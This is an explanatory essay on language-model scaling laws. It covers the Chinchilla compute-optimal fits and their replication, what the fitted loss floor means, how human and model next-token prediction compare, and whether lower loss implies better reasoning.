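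OpenAI's clearest warning about the limits of scaling is in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, whose authors include Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan. The paper reports that the power law held up, but warns that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". Self-supervised prediction is the kind of pretraining that the scaling laws describe.

None of the paper's reasons depends on a constant in a formula. Pretraining gives every token equal weight, regardless of which predictions matter most. A useful assistant may need to take actions towards a goal, which is hard to express as predicting text. Language models also have no experience of video or the physical world. The paper notes that GPT-3 had particular trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and that it was trained on far more text than a person sees in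 a lifetime.

This warning is close to the pretraining claim, and it came from people who were scaling up pretraining at the time. They were judging the method and had no measurements showing where its limits were. They also thought other methods could help, such as learning from people what to aim for, adding images, and further training with reinforcement learning, so their warning doesn't support the system claim.

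## Read DeepMind's compute-optimal fit and check how firm it is

In DeepMind's 2022 study, Hoffmann and colleagues asked how large a model to train, and on how much text, with a fixed amount of compute. They used three methods, and only one of them, fitting a formula to the losses, gives a floor. That fit was flawed, and when other researchers redid it, they got a floor of about 1.82 instead of 1.69.

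### Three ways to find the best model size

The DeepMind team trained over 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Most had more than 500 million, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

In one method, DeepMind trained each model size four times, for different lengths of time, and then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The size of the model with the lowest loss grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

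Another method was to fix the compute in advance. The team chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. At a fixed budget, a bigger model has to train on less text. Very small models can't make full use of their text and very large ones train on too little, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. This best size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

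The team also fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of runs and used it to calculate that the best model size grows as C^0.46.

| Method | Model size grows as | Training tokens grow as | Growth in model size from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 times |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 times |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 times |
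| OpenAI, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4 times |

DeepMind's three results look alike, but small differences in the exponent lead to large differences over a long extrapolation. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the lowest-loss method gives 216 trillion training tokens, while the formula gives 1,426 trillion.

To test the advice, the team used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods suggested that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would have been a better use of the same compute. So the team trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of texts for testing language models. Some of that gain may be contamination, since Chinchilla trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include the test passages. The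 team therefore put more weight on tests such as MMLU, where Chinchilla's average was 7.6 percentage points higher. It did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the 57 subjects, though two of those were college mathematics and formal logic.

Other tests also supported growing model and data equally. The fixed-budget method gave exponents of 0.50 on another set of web pages and 0.53 on computer code, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM 2 team later found much the same. But the only two comparable runs at very large scale were Gopher and Chinchilla, with none in between.

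### Why OpenAI had favoured larger models

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed OpenAI's learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it during training, which reduces the loss further towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models and took the losses for shorter training from partway through these runs. The learning rate was still high at that point, so a run with a schedule matched to the shorter length would have reached a lower loss.

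This explanation accounts for little of the gap. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They copied the main features of OpenAI's set-up and got an exponent of about 0.85 for model size. (OpenAI's figure was 0.88 before it adjusted for batch size and 0.73 afterwards.) Then they changed the set-up step by step and measured the exponent again on two collections of web text.

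| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of OpenAI's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of the network turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count, as OpenAI did, understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study but by about 90% for the smallest.

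Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI used a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens for every model. For the smallest models, this was at least as long as their best training run, so they had to train on extra text to finish it. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of data, which made the need for data seem to grow slowly as compute increased.

Matching the decay moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reached DeepMind's result with no decay at all.

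In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song attribute more of the difference to how OpenAI counted parameters. They assumed a version of DeepMind's formula was correct, simulated 20 models in OpenAI's size range and left the embeddings out of the count, as OpenAI had. The best model size then appeared to grow as C^0.74 to C^0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The two studies differ on how much the counting method alone explains, but both found that the learning-rate schedule had only a small effect.

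When Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's exponent, their line explained 99.8% of the variation in the best model size, but the exponent was still wrong for well-trained models. A close fit therefore doesn't show that DeepMind's formula is right either.

### The formula and three worked examples

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

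The fitted loss has the general form E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the floor. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms add up to the excess loss, which is the part that scaling can remove.

The team split the loss this way for a theoretical reason. The best possible Transformer with N parameters has a slightly higher loss than an ideal predictor, and a real Transformer, trained in one pass through a limited text, has a higher loss still. Theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of around 0.5 for the terms that describe these two gaps. The fitted exponents are lower, but the team did not regard them as permanent and wrote that future models and training methods should try to raise them.

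| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

(The terms are rounded, so they may not add up exactly.)

Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, is nearly twice the size of Gopher and took about 1.7 times the compute, but its predicted loss is almost the same. According to the formula, this is because its developers used too little text, but someone who compared only these two models might conclude that scaling had stopped working. Chinchilla used roughly as much compute as Gopher, but its predicted excess loss is nearly a fifth lower.

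### How fast the excess loss falls

To find out what more compute can achieve, we need the best split between parameters and tokens at each budget, known as the compute-optimal split. Because C ≈ 6ND, 1% more parameters costs as much compute as 1% more tokens. At the best split, the two must lower the loss equally, or else it would pay to move compute from one to the other. Adding 1% to the parameters shrinks the size term by about α per cent, and adding 1% to the tokens shrinks the data term by about β per cent, so at the best split

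α × size term = β × data term

For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070. A small percentage increase in training text would have lowered the loss about four times as much as the same percentage increase in parameters.

If this equation is to hold at every budget, the size term and the data term have to shrink at the same rate as compute grows. That happens when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Each term then falls as

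C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the excess loss scales as compute to the power −0.154. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the excess loss. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute.

At large scale, DeepMind's formula predicts smaller gains from compute than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's compute exponent is smaller, at only 0.050. This is because OpenAI's exponent applies to the whole loss and DeepMind's only to the part above E. For Chinchilla, that part is about 0.25 nats. Ten times the compute would remove 30% of it, lowering the total loss by about 0.07 nats, or 4%, while OpenAI's law predicts an 11% fall.

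The two formulas predict the same rate of improvement when the total loss is about 2.5 nats, a level that both teams' runs covered. At that level, a third of the loss is excess loss. Pearce and Song attribute OpenAI's low exponent partly to the lack of a constant in its formula.

### The replication

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI checked the formula using data recovered from a graph in DeepMind's paper. The graph shows each training run as a dot, with its position giving the model size and compute and its colour giving the loss. The researchers extracted the dots from the PDF and matched their colours to the scale beside the graph, which let them read the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs but left five out of the main analysis because those five had trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had unusually high losses.

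The published formula fitted these data badly, mostly because of rounding. The unrounded value of β, which the researchers found in comments in the paper's source file, is 0.2849. Because D is so large, rounding β to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. The rounding also changes whether an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would beat Chinchilla. Its predicted loss is slightly higher than Chinchilla's with the rounded constants (1.941 against 1.937) and slightly lower with the unrounded ones (1.914 against 1.921).

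The unrounded constants were still not the best fit. A fitting program adjusts the constants in steps and stops when further steps barely improve the fit. The DeepMind team had set the program to average the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too soon. DeepMind's researchers have confirmed the mistake. The mistake also explains why they reported an implausibly narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Epoch estimates that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

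| | Published | Unrounded | New fit, 240 runs | New fit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.345 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Compute needed to halve the excess loss | 91 times | 88 times | 49 times | 35 times |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Chinchilla's excess loss | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

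A good reason to prefer the new fit is that it matches DeepMind's other two methods. All three give about 20 training tokens per parameter for a model at Chinchilla's scale, which is also about what Chinchilla used. DeepMind's original formula implied about 70. With the new fit, both sides of the equation for the best split come to 0.028 for Chinchilla, which implies that Chinchilla was about the right size.

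The correction partly supports both sides of the debate about limits. It raises the floor, which leaves less loss for scaling to remove, but halving the loss above that floor takes about half as much extra compute as the original fit implied. Besiroglu and colleagues warn that many results based on the old constants may need revising, including some of Epoch's own and a popular blog post about running out of training data.

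The new estimate of the floor, E, is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.03, so DeepMind's 1.69 is about four standard errors too low. But restoring the five omitted runs, about 2% of the data, raises E by 0.07, more than twice the standard error. The constant B is even less certain. It is 2,085 without those runs and 12,530 with them, and the second estimate has a standard error of 61,650.

### The floor lies outside the data

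The table shows why E is so hard to measure. Across the four versions of the formula, Chinchilla's predicted loss varies by about 5%, but its excess loss varies by a factor of two. The data constrain the total loss fairly well but give much weaker constraints on how much of it is a floor and how much scaling can remove.

For a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, which uses the largest of DeepMind's nine fixed compute budgets, the unrounded DeepMind constants predict a loss of 2.204 and the new fit predicts 2.219. The difference of 0.015 nats is not much more than the error in reading a colour off the graph. At infinite scale, the two predictions differ by 0.124 nats, eight times as much. Both fits put this model at least 0.4 nats above the floor, so neither was fitted to runs that came close to it.

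A standard error can't capture all of this uncertainty, because it assumes that the formula has the right shape. The formula implies that the best model size follows an exact power law, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs in their data that it grows more slowly than that at high compute. When they fitted lines separately to the first, middle and last thirds of the compute frontier, they got different predictions. They left the problem to later research.

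Porian and colleagues also saw some curvature when they plotted the lowest loss against compute, and found it fairly consistent with a power law that levels off. This gives some support for including a constant in the formula, but a slight bend is weak evidence about where the curve will end up.

Even a formula that fits its data very well is less reliable far beyond them. In *Skaling*, DeepMind's formula explains 99.5% of the variation in one large set of runs, but its error is about three times as large on runs far outside the fitted range as on runs within it (2.46 against 0.77). When it is fitted to a sparser selection of the same runs, its error far outside the range rises to 9.82, compared with 1.57 for the paper's rival formula. With the full set, the rival is barely more accurate than DeepMind's that far out. An infinitely large model is much further from the data than the runs in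 any such test.

### Other text and other models

Even a perfectly measured E would apply only to one kind of text and one way of dividing it into tokens. DeepMind used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If another tokenizer split the same text into 20% more tokens, the total information in the text would be the same, but the floor per token would fall from 1.69 to 1.41 without any model improving.

The training text matters even more. At Meta, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web dataset and fitted the same type of formula to each. The models had 100 million to 8 billion parameters. Some versions of the data had filters for offensive or garbled text, some had duplicates removed, and some contained passages that a language model had rewritten. Four of the fits give:

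| Training text | Fitted E | Compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text, exact duplicates removed | 0.05 | about 650 times |
| Filtered web text, duplicates left in | 0.50 | about 340 times |
| Web text with no rewritten passages | 1.42 | about 54 times |
| Two-thirds rewritten as questions and answers | 1.53 | about 33 times |

Some of this variation may be real, since a model trained on one kind of text won't learn to predict another perfectly. But a floor of 0.05 nats would mean that an ideal model could almost always predict the next token, which isn't believable for ordinary web text. More likely, the fits can't distinguish a low floor that the loss approaches slowly from a higher floor that it approaches quickly. In these four, the higher the floor, the faster the excess loss falls. The pattern is looser across the other datasets, but Epoch found the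 same trade-off when it refitted DeepMind's data.

Filtering also changed the best split of compute between model size and text. On one lightly filtered dataset, Ardalani and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.48, close to DeepMind's result. Further filtering lowered the exponent to between 0.30 and 0.34, which means most of any extra compute should go into more text. At the scale of today's large models, the best number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182 between datasets. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek had found the opposite in 2024, with better data calling for fewer tokens per parameter. "Better" may not mean the same thing in the two studies, but the best ratio is clearly not always DeepMind's 20 tokens per parameter.

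Cleaning the data can also shift the whole curve. The Meta team projected that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, would cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 100. That factor is uncertain because it depends on the fitted constants. The team also found that the best dataset for small models was often not the best for large ones.

DeepMind's formula covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Their total number of parameters doesn't determine the compute per token, so a formula for them needs at least one more variable. In an early attempt in 2022, Clark and colleagues related the loss to model size and the number of experts, and found that adding experts helped less as the models grew. But they trained every model on the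 same number of tokens, as OpenAI did in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that this may have made the benefit look smaller than it is.

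## Interpret the floor: what 1.69 means and what it does not

If DeepMind's estimate of 1.69 nats were exactly right, a model that reached it would predict the text as well as possible. In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues define the floor as the lowest loss any function could achieve when turning the preceding text into probabilities for the next token. This includes functions that aren't Transformers or even neural networks, so the floor would apply to people and future machines too.

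### Why 1.69 is not an error rate

| | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as DeepMind's formula predicts | 1.94 | 2.79 | 6.9 | 14% |
| The floor | 1.69 | 2.44 | 5.4 | 18% |

The last column is a geometric mean: multiply together the probabilities of all the tokens that came next, then take the root. Even a perfect predictor would typically give the correct token only an 18% chance. (With the refitted floor of 1.82, it would be 16%.)

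A loss sets bounds on how often a predictor's first choice is right, but it doesn't determine the exact figure. If the entropy of the text is 1.69 nats per token and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a perfect predictor's first choice must be right between 18% and 87% of the time. The lower figure applies if every choice is among roughly five equally likely tokens. The upper figure applies if one token always has an 87% chance and the other 13% is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. A perfect predictor at this floor therefore can't be 94% accurate, since that would require an entropy of 0.85 nats or less.

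Results from real models suggest a figure well inside these bounds. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports perplexity and accuracy for three models on the Pile. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, had a perplexity of 29, and its first choice was right 48% of the time. The largest, with 6 billion, had a perplexity of 12 and was right 58% of the time. Extending that trend to a perplexity of 5.4 gives an accuracy of about two-thirds, but this is a rough guess because DeepMind used different text and a different vocabulary.

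A perfect predictor would then miss about a third of all tokens, but these misses would not be mistakes in reasoning. For example, a model might predict that a character orders coffee when the story says tea, even though the earlier text fits either.

The floor is also an average over all tokens, and the tokens that test reasoning may add almost nothing to it. When the preceding text determines the next token, as in a correct sum, that token's entropy is zero. A model could be at the floor and get every such token right. The exception is text that contains mistakes, such as a forum full of bad arithmetic, where even a perfect predictor would give wrong answers some probability.

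The forum's 94% figure may come from one of three similar numbers from the DeepMind and OpenAI papers, or from somewhere else. None of the three is a limit on accuracy. In DeepMind's paper, Chinchilla's vocabulary shares 94.15% of its tokens with Gopher's, and the best specially trained system at the time scored 93.9% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which Chinchilla scored 80.8%. OpenAI's 2020 paper measured performance by loss, so it gives no accuracy ceiling. Under its data law, doubling the training text multiplies the loss by 0.94.

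### What else the constant may contain

A better version of the floor claim is that E may include some loss from whatever Transformers can't learn at any size, because DeepMind's researchers estimated it by fitting a curve to Transformers' losses. The same may be true of OpenAI's constants for images.

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a blog post by Matthew Barnett, objects that the constant is only the loss that one architecture, with one training method, would reach on one collection of text. Barnett agrees that the constant might not equal the entropy. For example, a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it can't use earlier clues. But he argues that the two should match if the family of models is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

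Researchers sometimes use such a constant to describe a training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the amount of data, increased the model's size, and used the level where the loss would flatten out as the best their method could achieve. They had first improved that method, partly by making weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, 30 times stronger than usual. Their estimate therefore depends on the amount of text and the training settings as well as on the language.

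DeepMind's constant is meant to exclude error from limited data, because the formula has a separate term for that. But we can't tell from the losses how much of the constant is entropy and how much is permanent error caused by a weakness of Transformers. The 1.69 could be all entropy, or it could be 1.60 of entropy and 0.09 of permanent error.

Even 0.09 nats could matter, because an obvious error in understanding can add very little to the average loss, as Gwern's example of the wrong pronoun showed. So the fitted floor doesn't rule out a permanent weakness in reasoning. To establish a ceiling, a sceptic would have to show that the permanent error exists, that it falls on tokens that need reasoning, and that people don't make the same error. The 1.69 figure can't establish any of these. OpenAI's maths experiment is better evidence because a perfect solver's loss would be zero, which at least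 separates error from entropy.

### How well people predict text

The evidence suggests that people predict text much worse than a model at the floor would, so the floor probably does not keep models below human ability.

In 1951, Shannon used guessing experiments to estimate the entropy of English at roughly one bit per letter. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter. Someone who puts a fifth of their money on the letter that comes next has in effect given it a probability of 0.2, so their cross-entropy loss over a passage can be calculated from their winnings. Cover and King estimated the entropy at about 1.3 bits per letter.

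Hoffmann and colleagues report lower losses for Chinchilla, with 0.67 bits per byte on web pages and between 0.55 and 0.68 on two collections of books. (A byte is one character in ordinary English text.) By the formula, the floor is 13% below Chinchilla's loss, which would put it at around 0.58 bits per character on the web pages. That is below even Gwern's estimate of 0.7 for people, and about half of what Cover and King measured. The comparison is loose, since the human experiments left out capitals and punctuation, and Chinchilla may have trained on some of the books.

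Shlegeris and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing people and models on the same text, split into the models' tokens. On a game website, 60 people read random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the next token. After each guess, they saw the right answer and then guessed the following token. The players were staff and advisers at the researchers' lab and members of a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour.

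| | First guess correct |
|---|---|
| All players | 29% |
| Players with at least 50 guesses | 30% |
| Players with over 500 guesses | 26% to 32% |
| GPT-3 | 56% |

Across 18,530 guesses, every player did worse than the smallest model in the comparison, which has 125 million parameters. Practice hardly helped. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses spent about five hours each and still scored near the average.

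Part of the gap may come from the tokens, since players hadn't studied how the vocabulary splits words. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this was because split words had confused people, because the filter also removed many rare names, which a model is more likely than a person to predict correctly.

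### Estimating a person's loss

Counting correct guesses doesn't measure loss, and nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore ran a second game, in which 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). The players rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%.

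Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. Suppose someone thinks token A has a 50% chance, B 30% and C 20%, and the real token is B. The odds relative to B are 1.67 for A, 1 for B and 0.67 for C. These add up to 3.33, and 1 divided by 3.33 is 0.3, the person's probability for B. With a full vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions per token, so the researchers asked about a small sample of likely tokens and weighted the answers to make up for the rest.

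People again did worse than GPT-2 small, but this result is less reliable than the first. It rests on 1,640 comparisons covering only 120 tokens. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and overconfident players get a high loss even with a good sense of what comes next. The small samples have the opposite effect, making every predictor's loss look too low. In the researchers' tests, this error was at most about half a bit with around 40 samples per passage, but the human experiment had only about 10.

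Earlier comparisons are either similar or much weaker. In a study by Goldstein and others, 50 people predicting the words in a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time. A widely cited claim puts human perplexity at 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Researchers got the human figure by fitting a curve to people's judgments of how human-like some sentences were, then extending it far beyond the data.

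### Why better prediction did not bring human reasoning

These results remove the main support for the floor claim. A model at the floor would predict web text much better than people do, so the floor can't be what keeps it from reasoning as well as people do.

They also weaken an argument made by scaling enthusiasts. In 2019, GPT-2 small already predicted text better than the players, and it plainly couldn't reason at human level. Gwern had argued that the remaining gap in loss between a good model and a person came mostly from reasoning. If people's loss is already higher than the model's, no such gap exists. The argument can hold only if we compare the model with a perfect predictor instead of a person.

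Shlegeris and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the difference between writing and predicting text. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to give sensible probabilities to all of them, which uses capacity on details that don't affect whether a text makes sense. Prediction also rewards knowing a huge number of facts. As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out, a model may beat people at prediction because it stores more general knowledge, yet still be poor at planning.

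### Skalse's argument against strong scaling

Joar Skalse uses the same finding to argue against the idea that scaling up language models, with fairly minor additions, will produce AGI. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a post written soon after ChatGPT's release, sets out the usual case for that idea. In that argument, answering questions at human level would require general intelligence, and any question can be turned into a next-word prediction task. Models keep getting better at prediction and are on track to match or beat the human level of loss, so with enough scale they will have general intelligence.

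But Skalse replies that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had all passed the human level of prediction, and none answered questions as well as people. The enthusiast therefore needs something stronger than human-level prediction, and Skalse considers two possibilities.

One argument for scaling is that the loss is heading for a level so low that a model there could answer any question. Skalse objects that a lookup table would meet the same condition. The table would store every passage it has seen, together with what came next, and guess blindly about anything new. With enough text and memory, its loss would also fall to the entropy of the text, but it would need far too much text to be a practical route to AGI. Anyone arguing for scaling therefore has to show that models get there with a practical amount of data and compute.

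The lookup table undermines the floor claim just as much. If E is the entropy of text, the table and a brilliant reasoner have the same floor, so we can't use the floor to tell which one we have. They differ in how much text they need, which we can see in how fast the loss falls. Language models are far better than a lookup table on this measure, because they already predict new passages well, while the table would be useless on any passage it hadn't stored.

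The other possibility is that a model must develop all the abilities of an intelligent system before its loss reaches the floor. Skalse sees no good reason to expect this of a system whose training rewards text that would be unsurprising on the internet. People used to think a computer would need human-like strategy to win at chess, but searching through large numbers of moves turned out to be enough.

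One commenter replies that people on the internet use logic and weigh evidence, so the simplest program that predicts their writing would probably do the same. Skalse answers that training almost certainly doesn't find the simplest program, and that it might instead find a huge collection of shallow rules of thumb that together produce convincing text.

Another commenter questions the human comparison. People may predict words much better unconsciously while reading than when asked to name the next word in a game. The training loss also weights every word equally, so a model could make fewer errors than a person but make them on more important words. Skalse largely agrees, and says the point was only to show that human-level prediction and human-level intelligence are different.

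This part of the argument convincingly shows that passing the human level of prediction proves little, but it doesn't show that further improvement will fail to produce reasoning. Skalse doesn't claim that it does and describes the post as a collection of arguments, none of which strongly refutes scaling. A third commenter points out that companies had already moved beyond plain scaling, since ChatGPT owed much of its improvement to further training on carefully chosen data.

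### The direct approach: from excess loss to human-level work

DeepMind's formula can also support the opposite conclusion. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use it to estimate how much compute would be enough for a model to do human-level work. Their "direct approach" is to ask how much text a model can write before an expert can tell that no person wrote it.

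The method assumes that a model whose work nobody can tell from an expert's must be at least as competent as the expert, because a judge could spot it if it made more mistakes. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program may play Go superbly in a style that no one would mistake for a person's. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the compute needed to reach that ability, and some other kind of training might need much less.

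If E is the entropy of text, the excess loss in the scaling law is the average evidence per token that separates human writing from the model's. In the earlier coin example, a model that gave heads a probability of 0.9 had a loss 0.511 nats above the entropy of a fair coin. Each toss of the fair coin also gives an observer, on average, 0.511 nats of evidence that the tosses don't follow the model's probabilities.

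Suppose a judge starts at even odds and stops reading when 90% sure either way. At that point the odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. One time in ten the judge stops at the wrong answer, so the average net evidence needed is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. The number of tokens the judge has to read is then

tokens ≈ slowdown × 1.76 / excess loss

The slowdown is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one, who would know both sets of probabilities exactly. Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25 nats by the published formula, so a perfect judge would need about 7 tokens to detect it. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 350 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

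Suppose the task is to write a scientific paper. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* puts the average paper at about 5,600 tokens. With a slowdown of 50, the excess loss must fall to 50 × 1.76 / 5,600, or 0.016 nats. At Chinchilla's compute, the published formula gives an excess of 0.24 with the best split between parameters and tokens, so the excess must fall by a factor of 15. Because the excess scales as compute to the power −0.154, this takes about 50 million times Chinchilla's compute, or 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, though the result depends heavily on the judge.

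| Slowdown | Excess loss needed (nats) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 0.0003 | 4 × 10⁴² |
| 10 | 0.003 | 1 × 10³⁶ |
| 50 | 0.016 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 250 | 0.078 | 9 × 10²⁶ |

The refitted version of DeepMind's formula lowers the figure for a slowdown of 50 to about 2 × 10²⁹, less than a hundredth of its earlier value.

No one had measured the slowdown when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote their report, so they averaged colleagues' guesses, which put it most likely between 10 and 290. They also proposed an experiment to measure it, in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who or what had written it. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett gives 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP as a central estimate and 10⁴⁰ as a "reasonable hard upper bound", but thinks the method will most likely prove useless for forecasting.

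Epoch AI combined the method with trends in spending, chips and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The default settings gave a 57% chance that it would arrive by 2030. Much of the forecast depends on extrapolation, and other forecasters probably wouldn't accept the method's assumptions. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that participants in one forecasting tournament put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 below 20%, although the model still implied that it would arrive by then.

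### Objections to the direct approach

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* asks why a loss near the floor should indicate human-level reasoning when people are so bad at predicting tokens. Barnett answers that the method depends on whether people can tell a long machine-written text from a human one, and hardly at all on how well they predict. If a model makes reasoning errors, they will eventually reveal that a machine wrote the text. This is a good answer, and it avoids the mistake that Skalse attacks. The target is the excess loss at which readers can no longer detect those errors, which is far below the loss of any human predictor.

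Other objections are harder to answer. A published paper follows many failed ideas and experiments, so its length may be a poor measure of how much thinking went into it. Important papers also go beyond everything written before them, and a model could imitate average papers perfectly without being able to write an important one. Barnett replies that models already produce new work, such as poems, but accepts that science requires observing the world as well as thinking well.

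DeepMind's formula also predicts the average loss over a mixture of web pages, books, news and code. Another commenter points out that this average could keep falling because a model gets better at other kinds of text, without improving on scientific text. Barnett says that better data on scientific text would help, but that none was available.

The most serious problem is that the method treats the whole floor, E, as entropy. If some of it is permanent error, a judge can use that error too, and no amount of compute will remove it. With 0.05 nats of permanent error, a judge with a slowdown of 50 would detect even an infinitely large model after about 1,800 tokens, less than a third of a paper. Over a full paper, 0.016 nats, less than 1% of E, would be enough for the same judge to detect the model. The published and refitted values of E, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by 0.13 nats, about eight times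 that amount.

The direct approach can't guarantee that scaling will reach human-level work, since that would require knowing the entropy of text far more precisely than anyone does. A small permanent error wouldn't prove the sceptics right either. It would show that a judge could tell the model's writing from a person's, but the model could differ only in style or word choice and still reason as well as a person.

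## Connect prediction loss to reasoning ability

Anyone who uses the scaling laws to argue about reasoning has to show how loss and reasoning are connected. Two models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in how well they reason, and a model's loss can fall noticeably without its reasoning improving.

### One token in a thousand

Suppose an argument is 1,000 tokens long and a single token decides whether it is right, such as a "not" in the conclusion. A strong model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and a weak model gives it 0.12, so the strong model usually gets the argument right and the weak model usually gets it wrong. The weak model's loss on that token is about 2 nats higher. If the models do equally well on the other 999 tokens, their average losses differ by about 2/1,000, or 0.002 nats.

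According to DeepMind's published formula, about 5% more compute would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by that much. The gap is also too small to detect in the losses that Epoch AI's researchers read off DeepMind's graph.

Now suppose the weak model learns more names and stock phrases, which lowers its loss by 0.01 nats on every token except the deciding one. Its average loss then falls below the strong model's, but it still gets the argument wrong.

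We therefore can't use a forecast that ten times the compute will lower the loss by 4% to predict whether reasoning will improve a lot, a little or not at all. That depends on which tokens the model gets better at predicting, which we can't work out from the average loss.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaging the loss discards useful information. They trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's scores on 66 tasks from the model's scores during the first 20% of training. One version of the network also received the probabilities the model had given to 256,000 individual words. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, a curve that converts average loss into a score, was off by 3.56 points, even with the model's true future loss as input.

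Another version of the network was given only the average probability. On eight of the ten benchmarks listed in the paper, it did worse than a version given no information about the text predictions. The language models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and many of the tasks test common sense or general knowledge more than long reasoning. Still, the result supports the idea that models with equal average losses can have different abilities.

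### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence on how scores change with scale. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above chance.

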